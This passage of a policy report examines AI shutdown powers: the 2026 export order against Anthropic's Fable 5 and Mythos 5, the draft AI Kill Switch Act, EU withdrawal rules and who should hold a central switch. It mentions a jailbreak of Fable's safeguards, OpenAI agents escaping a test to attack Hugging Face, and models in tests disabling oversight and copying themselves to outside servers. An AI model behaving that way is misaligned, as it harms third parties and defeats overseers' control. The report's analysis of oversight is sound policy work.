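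The models returned in stages. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations and kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

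### What customers and allies lost

Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, so the damage was probably greatest where people needed the newest model's particular capabilities. Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of which used Anthropic's models to find flaws in critical systems before attackers did.

Parts of the American government also lost access to Mythos 5, including parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a report that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had access only through Glasswing. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. Whoever issued the order may not have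 known who depended on the model, so it is worth listing critical users before an emergency.

Allies had even less warning. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

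Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that over 100 senior American and allied experts had done so by the end of the week.

According to Lawfare, competitors responded to the order by promoting alternatives. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models. The order may therefore have moved some users towards models that no government can withdraw. Nobody has measured how many switched, and advertising is weak evidence that any did.

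The government had also just told its agencies, in a memorandum of 5 June, to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces relied. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, a week later, the government made Anthropic disable a system on which allies relied.

### Whether export law allowed the order

When someone uses Fable 5, they send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive an answer, while the model's weights stay on those servers. The order's legality depends largely on whether that exchange counts as an export.

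Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", but only if the technology is released to that person. In 2016 the same Commerce bureau explained that potential access that does not reveal the technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, which the rules still exclude from deemed exports.

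Commerce also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from particular countries. The order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That argument justifies blocking such answers, but it would support banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

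On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to identify the legal authority for the order, the technical evidence behind it and the criteria for lifting it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's consultation process for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was required. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

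### The order compared with a vehicle recall

Anthropic called the order a recall, and the nearest equivalent for cars is a recall that the manufacturer contests:

| | Contested vehicle recall | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | NHTSA must find a safety defect and give the manufacturer the information behind its decision | Commerce cited a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published threshold |
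| Notice | The manufacturer and other interested people can respond before the final decision | Officials made calls on the same day, then issued an order with immediate effect |
| Scope | The vehicles with the defect, which owners can often keep driving until the repair | All foreign nationals, and in practice every user |
| Appeal | The manufacturer can contest the order in court, while owners may get a provisional notice | Anthropic complied and negotiated; another company sued |
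| Closure | The manufacturer provides a free remedy and reports progress for about five years | Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, without published criteria |

The vehicle procedure would be too slow for a serious jailbreak, because attackers around the world can use a published jailbreak the same night, whereas describing a car's defect online does not spread it. An emergency power over AI models therefore has to allow action before a hearing. But officials could still give the company their evidence within a day or two, explain what would end the order, and let it expire unless they renew it, none of which would have delayed the order of 12 June.

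Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei had called for such a power days before the order. Anthropic argued that the standard used against Fable would stop almost every new release if applied consistently, because no developer can prevent all narrow jailbreaks.

The lack of a formal process also affects how companies treat voluntary ones. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to share models with the government before release, without creating a licensing system. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share their models voluntarily. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could make developers less open with the government. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a product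 that Amazon sells, so other companies may hesitate to report future bypasses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). A draft dated 13 July would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated shutdown power, exercised through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

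The draft covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. A system is covered only if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the Act's passage and every year afterwards. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services are exempt.

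The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", similar to the term O'Brien and colleagues used for such measures in 2023.

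The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
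- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing do not count. The $100 million damage threshold is high for ordinary faults. On the earlier assumptions, the office agent's misdirected files and deleted folders do $400,000 of harm a day across the fleet, so reaching the threshold would take 250 days. Even then, the draft does not specify whether the Secretary could add thousands of small losses together.

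The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then preserve the weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must check this by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights also keeps the faulty version available for testing a later fix.

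A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that ignored an emergency order for 19 days, the length of time Fable was unavailable, would risk up to $380 million.

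The draft bill does not specify when an order expires, what a company must prove to have it lifted, or whether the company may see the evidence. CISA's audit would check whether the company had stopped the model, but not whether a later repair had made it safe. The bill also does little about open-weight models. Its only provision on them is for CISA to consider, when it updates the definitions, how developers distribute weights.

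In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Moran's related AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Another related bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concerns oversight of the most advanced models. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but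 she had not published its text by the end of the month.

### Would the Act have allowed the Fable 5 order?

Lieu and Moran think their bill deals with the problem. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the use of export law against Fable and Mythos as awkward and says that the bill "addresses the problems" of that case and of the break-in at Hugging Face. The draft's definitions do not support this:

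| Requirement in the draft | Facts of the Fable 5 case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing power | One of Anthropic's two newest and most powerful models | Probably |
| At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, though Claude models as a group earned far more than $500 million | Only if "technology" means the whole Claude family |
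| A covered incident has occurred | Researchers bypassed a safeguard; nobody reported deaths, large losses or resistance to shutdown | No |
| The incident happened outside structured testing | Amazon's researchers were testing the model | Probably not |
| The order is proportionate | A worldwide shutdown over a technique that a new classifier could block | Doubtful |

Based on the public facts, an order under the Act would have been unlawful because no covered incident had occurred. The government's best argument would be that Fable had gone against Anthropic's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the draft gives as an example of loss of control. But the draft's definition applies only if a system pursues an unintended goal outside testing, and Fable was doing what the researchers asked.

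Proof that a group linked to China had used the bypass would answer the objection about testing. But the Secretary would still need one of the four kinds of incident, and misuse by a spy would not count as a model pursuing its own goal. So the Secretary might have had to wait until an attack had caused $100 million in damage.

The revenue test is probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, it exempts every new model until the calendar year after it has earned $500 million, even though people are most likely to discover unexpected dangers in a model's first weeks. CISA could fix this through its power to redefine covered companies, but Congress could do so more simply by counting a developer's revenue from all its models.

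The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal nobody had given them and attacked real systems, which looks like a loss of control. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the draft would still cover only systems that a company offers to others.

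Even a better-drafted Act would not necessarily prevent another letter like the one of 12 June, because the draft amends only the Homeland Security Act and leaves Commerce's export powers as they are. Officials who could not meet the Act's conditions could go back to export law, which has no 48-hour petition and no duty to act proportionately. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, and Rozenshtein both want Congress to settle the rules. To do that, Congress would also have to say when export controls apply to people who merely use a model.

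It could also let officials act on a credible risk before any harm occurs. The order would cover only the dangerous function and would expire within a few days unless the government produced evidence. In June, officials could have made Anthropic block more cybersecurity work in Fable while the company trained the new classifier. People using the model for other work could have continued.

### European powers

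The EU's AI Act provides for withdrawals but treats models and finished systems differently. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

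The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them against Fable 5 in June. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities power over AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can itself restrict or remove the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. This procedure has applied since August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, so for now the procedure seems useful mainly against practices the Act bans outright.

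The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 and lets national authorities order the recall of dangerous consumer products. In a recall, the company must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The regulation clearly covers a toy or household robot with an agent inside. It is much less certain that it covers the office agent, because businesses use that software as a service.

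European law gives companies more procedural protection than the American order did. Companies normally have at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, though it can act sooner in an emergency. But these powers only let authorities remove products from the European market, so they would not have helped the EU keep Mythos 5 when the US government cut off access.

Some proposals target data centres instead of models. The British government has refused one of these, an amendment on shutting down data centres. Such a power could stop any model running in a British data centre, including a downloaded one, but not a model that serves British users from servers abroad.

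## Who should hold the power to switch agents off

Customers, developers, cloud firms and governments can each already stop some copies of an agent. It is harder to decide whether anyone should have a central switch for the whole fleet. A central switch would be the fastest way to end a danger common to every copy, but its holder could interrupt 38 million tasks a day, which is every task not running on customers' own machines.

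### How a central switch can go wrong

A switch may fail when someone needs it, as OpenAI's first attempt to contain its agents did in July 2026. Someone may also press the switch by mistake. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming missile during a drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no correction message ready. So staff who can stop an agent also need a rehearsed way to restart it.

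An attacker may take control of the switch. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them across Europe. A 2024 proposal, described on Slashdot, was for AI chips that would stop or slow down unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. The proposal warned that criminals might target this mechanism.

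The rightful holder may also misuse the switch, a company for commercial gain or a government for political ends. But remote disabling can also serve a good purpose. When Russian forces stole farm machinery from a Ukrainian dealer in 2022 and took it to Chechnya, someone locked it remotely and the thieves could not use it. The ability to disable something is also not proof of abuse. Norwegian tests in 2025 found that a Chinese manufacturer could in theory stop its electric buses in Oslo remotely, but did not find that it had ever done so.

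### Newag's trains

The best-documented case of suspected commercial misuse involves trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag. Several stopped working while an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing them, and its mechanics and electricians could not find out why. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* reports that the Lower Silesian Railway lost the use of its six longest trains and had to cut its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but Newag's 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one. SPS then hired the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector.

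Three of the group's researchers found code that automatically disabled a train if it stood idle for 21 days or if its GPS placed it at an independent repair centre or a competitor's yard, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*.

The researchers showed that the locks existed and what triggered them, but we can still only infer who wrote the code and why. In its *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), Newag calls the accusation absurd and argues that it had no interest in causing faults, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business and reliable trains build its reputation. This defence is weak, because 5% of a large manufacturer's business can still be worth protecting, and it is hard to think of a safety reason to lock a train at a competitor's address.

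Newag also sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement, demanding almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has acknowledged the researchers did not modify the trains' software. That makes it harder to blame the researchers for the locks, but does not prove who installed them.

The researchers could find the locks because the workshop had the trains. A customer of a hosted agent doesn't have that kind of access to the agent. If the office agent's developer made it stall whenever a customer connected a rival's calendar, the customer would see only an unexplained fault. To find the cause, an outside auditor would need to inspect the code on the developer's servers.

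### The International Criminal Court's email

A government can get an agent switched off by threatening the company that holds the switch. On 6 February 2025, after the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Anyone who breaks such sanctions risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

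Nobody disputes that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, but it is unclear who disconnected it. Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. A Microsoft spokesperson later told British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had turned off the account. Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* cites a report by The Register that the company asked Parliament in February 2026 to correct that evidence. Yet Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about users' access. There is no public evidence that American officials asked for this particular account to be cut off.

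Accounts of the damage differ too. Heise's *Criminal Court* described the court as virtually paralysed in 2025. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, later told Justice Info that the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's work at first but had not stopped investigations. The sanctions had reached eleven officials by December 2025. Thorne said that sanctions on the whole court would "bring things to a halt".

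Companies afraid of prosecution may cut off more than the law requires. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this. The court backed up its evidence and in October 2025 confirmed that it was moving from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative. The threat had arisen suddenly, but becoming independent of Microsoft was slow, and the court had not finished the move.

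### No vendor may switch off the military's AI

Governments also fear the off switches that companies hold. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian. A defence ministry could read a warning in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, in which Smith told staff that Microsoft, like every company, decides which products and services to offer its customers.

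The United States tried to rule out such decisions with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026. President Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI that American forces depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

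A promise not to use the switch may not be enough, because the memorandum refers to the capability itself. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can always stop it. To remove that capability, an agency would need its own copy of the model on machines the vendor cannot reach. But the memorandum mentions "contractual clauses or other means", so officials may settle for a contractual ban.

The policy is reasonable for a system in use during a battle, but it makes safety recalls harder. If the developer discovers that a model sometimes misreads orders, it cannot withdraw the military's copies, where the fault could be most dangerous. The military would need its own engineers to restrict or patch them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop their models, so a company that sells to the armed forces might struggle to comply with both the Act and the policy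 unless Congress exempts military copies.

A week later, the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off allies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told Just Security that the memorandum was a "study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the limits that vendors build into it. The order did not clearly breach the memorandum, which protects only American users. But allied forces have the same reason as American ones to want AI that no foreign company or government can turn off. If they all demand it, developers will have to hand over more copies of their models, and a recall might not reach those copies.

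### The case for a strong switch

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter, adds that in controlled tests models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A company that waits for an emergency to build a shutdown mechanism may be too late.

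A company that can stop its model may still fail to do so because it doesn't notice the danger, disagrees about it, or doesn't want to lose the revenue. The victims of a dangerous agent usually have no way to switch it off. According to *An AI 'Kill Switch'* by the campaign group ControlAI, a developer that notices a fault in another's system could need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI argues that a government might also need to stop several companies' systems at once, which no company has the authority to do.

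Some supporters also see commercial benefits. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says that customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can stop them, just as "brakes are the reason cars go fast." This argument seems sound for the companies' own controls, but it applies less well to a government switch, because customers may trust an agent less if officials can turn it off without warning.

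Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown ability. The result shows strong support for making companies build a switch, but it is much weaker evidence that voters want a particular official to control it.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that the ability to stop agents matters but achieves little alone. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, complains that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI did not know during those days that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so an official with a switch would not have known what to turn off. Better monitoring would probably have helped more than a faster shutdown order.

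### The case against

Critics mainly object to giving someone a powerful switch before settling the rules for its use. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would press the switch, what it would turn off and when pressing it would be justified. Ojha, in *The AI Kill Switch*, warns that the reasoning behind the order against Fable 5 would create a switch with "unclear activation criteria".

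A vague standard is especially dangerous if officials use it against companies they dislike. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI" and in the centralisation of control over advanced computing. He also thought Anthropic had invited strict controls by repeatedly warning about its own technology. The fear of retaliation has some support. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was likely unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. The blacklisting was separate from the Fable 5 order, so the ruling does not show that the order had the same motive.

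Europeans who want technological independence also object that they would live under an American switch without being able to vote for whoever controls it. After the order against Fable 5, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned at the G7 summit that cutting off allies weakens trust in American technology. France proposed a way for "trusted partners" to keep access. Ojha compares the order to the McMahon Act of 1946, with which the United States ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

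With a European model, a European government or company would hold the off switch instead of an American one, and a hospital in Lyon might have no more say over its use. Independence is most useful when it gives customers a choice of suppliers under different governments, so that no single order can stop all the suppliers.

None of these objections is a reason to give up the ability to stop an agent. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and calls mandatory switches bad policy inspired by science fiction. But selling a payment-handling agent that nobody could turn off would be hard to defend. The stronger criticism is that a law requiring a switch should take equal care to limit its use.

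### Comparing the possible holders

The speeds below are estimates and assume that someone has prepared the switch in advance.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Seconds to minutes, for its own copies | Knows what work depends on the agent, but not what happens elsewhere | To its customers and staff | To keep a useful agent running while outsiders bear the harm |
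| Developer | Minutes, for copies on its servers | Knows the model best and can compare reports across the fleet | To customers through contracts, and to regulators for some incidents | To protect revenue, or to hamper rivals and critics |
| Cloud firm | Minutes, for copies on its servers | Sees traffic, but may not understand the fault | To customers through contracts | To favour its own models or those of a company it has invested in |
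| Regulator | Hours, or days if it must first find the right company | Depends on evidence from others, but can combine reports from several firms | To courts and elected politicians | To punish critics, or to stop too much for fear of blame |
| Court | Usually days or weeks, hours in an emergency | Knows what the parties present | Publishes reasons, and a higher court can reverse it | Little, though judges may defer to officials on security |
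| International body | Probably days or more | Depends on what governments share | Unclear, since no single electorate controls it | Members may use it against rivals or block action against themselves |

No holder is well suited in every respect, so the right one depends on how much the stop would affect. A deployer should be able to stop its own copies of an agent at any time without asking anyone, because it suffers the outage and can restart the agent if stopping it was a mistake. Developers and cloud firms should be able to restrict a dangerous function across their servers, but should have to tell customers why.

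A regulator is best placed to switch agents off when a company refuses to act, or when several companies must stop their agents at once. Its orders should be temporary, and a court should decide whether to extend them. This would divide the power, as Leicht recommends in *Locked Down*. Leicht thinks governments will inevitably treat advanced AI as a security matter, and wants the resulting powers shared between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

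ControlAI also suggests an international switch that a world leader could use after finding evidence of a dangerous system. That would help if a model ran in many countries. But a government that distrusted the others would be unlikely to let them turn off its most important systems, and attackers would have one more switch to capture. An international body could more usefully pass on warnings and keep a list of people in each country who can act on them even at night.

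### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest effective measure | Damage from a mistake, an attack or misuse | Minutes if staff have prepared the options, longer if they must first find the cause |
| Two independent approvals | Mistakes, theft of one person's credentials and personal grudges | Minutes by day, perhaps an hour at night |
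| Expiry date | Commercial or political stops that outlast their reason | None at the start, but officials must find time to renew |
| Quick appeal | Mistakes and political misuse | None if the stop stays in force during the appeal |
| Public log | Hidden commercial or political use | None if publication comes afterwards |
| Drills | Failure of the switch and mistakes by its users | None in an emergency, and usually a gain |
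| Local fallback | Harm to users from any stop, including an attacker's | None, and officials can act sooner if fewer people would suffer |
| Exemption for critical services | Harm to people who depend on the agent | The danger continues in the exempt copies |

The narrowest measure should be the default because it helps even when the person pressing the switch has bad motives. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask which intervention would halt the incident with the least disruption. The measure still has to halt the incident, because a narrow one that leaves the danger in place can waste the time in which a broader one would have worked.

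Requiring two officials to approve a shutdown makes unjustified shutdowns less likely but increases the chance that a justified request is rejected. Suppose officials receive 20 requests a year to stop the office agent on the developer's servers, and two are justified. Each official independently approves 10% of the unjustified requests and rejects 10% of the justified ones.

| Rule | Wrong stops a year | Missed emergencies a year |
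|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Both officials must approve | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Either official can order a stop | 3.42 | 0.02 |

If each wrong stop lasts a day and costs $15 million, requiring both officials to approve a stop is the cheapest rule when a missed emergency costs less than $135 million. Above that, letting either official order a stop is cheapest. Relying on a single official is never the cheapest rule on these figures.

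A combined rule can do better by letting either official order a one-hour stop but requiring both to agree to extend it. An hour's outage costs about $625,000, so 3.42 mistaken stops a year would cost about $2.1 million, compared with $51 million if each lasted a day. This works only if the two officials are independent. Otherwise, both might agree to extend a mistaken stop because they answer to the same minister and share a grudge, or because they rely on the same faulty monitor.

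Expiry dates don't slow the response to an emergency, so the case for them is strong. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that would let the Commerce Department act on an imminent catastrophic risk, would limit a provisional order to 45 days and a final one to 90, and allow renewal only on new findings. Forty-five days is a long time to restrict a service that people depend on. Under a seven-day limit, officials would have had to justify the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 twice more before lifting them.

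An appeal has to be quick to be useful, and someone other than the official who gave the order must decide it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would first ask the Secretary who gave the order to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from blocking a provisional order and offer a hearing before an officer whom the Secretary appoints. Keeping the stop in force during an appeal is sensible, but a judge should be able to end it within days if the evidence is weak.

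A public log of who ordered each stop, who carried it out, and why it was ordered could have settled the argument over Khan's email. Some details may have to stay secret for as long as attackers could use them, but there is rarely a need to hide that an order was given.

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants test their emergency shutdown systems because a valve that nobody has closed for years may stick. The office agent's developer could run a small drill by stopping 1% of the tasks on its servers for five minutes, which would delay only about 1,000 tasks. The drill should also include restarting the tasks and calling the cloud firm outside working hours.

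Exempting critical services from shutdown is the most doubtful of these safeguards. A hospital may suffer most from an outage, but it may also suffer most from a faulty agent that keeps running. It would usually be better to give the hospital a tested fallback and a short warning, or let it turn off only the dangerous function. A permanent exemption makes sense only where nothing can replace the agent and staff on site can stop it themselves.

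### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and critics mostly agree that someone must be able to stop a dangerous agent. They differ over how often an emergency leaves no time for a second opinion. Suppose that one alarm in ten is genuine, and that a 20-minute check identifies nine false alarms in ten. A wrong stop lasts a day and costs $15 million. If *h* is the harm per minute in a genuine emergency, the check is worthwhile when

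0.9 × 0.9 × $15 million > 0.1 × 20 × *h*

or when *h* is below about $6 million a minute. The office agent's ordinary faults do about $200 of harm a minute, so officials would have plenty of time to check. A successful attack on a power grid might not leave them any.

If officials can reverse a wrong stop within an hour, the check is worthwhile only when the harm is below about $250,000 a minute, so acting first makes sense in many more cases. A fast, reliable way to restart a system, which some critics want, therefore also strengthens the case for stopping it quickly.

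Incident reports could show how often minutes matter if they recorded when the harm began, when someone noticed it, when someone decided to stop it, and when it stopped. If most of the harm came before anyone noticed, as at Hugging Face, supporters of new shutdown powers should put monitoring first. If much of it came while a company argued with officials, critics should accept a faster government order. The public record is too small to settle this yet, and companies that hesitated have little reason to publish the details.

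The other disagreement is about how far to trust governments. Critics argue that the ruling on the Pentagon's blacklist and the thin public evidence behind the Fable 5 order show how easily officials could abuse a stronger power. Supporters can reply that officials misused or stretched existing laws because Congress had not written a better one. Both could be right, because a new law would restrain officials only if they could no longer use a looser law instead.

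Critics would have reason to change their minds if officials issued a few narrow orders, published the evidence, lifted the orders on time and won when companies challenged them in court. Supporters should worry if orders fell mainly on companies that had quarrelled with the government, or if courts repeatedly struck them down. One order against one company cannot establish either pattern. Until there are more orders, the safer course is to require companies to build and test their off switches now, and to keep any government order brief and subject to court oversight.
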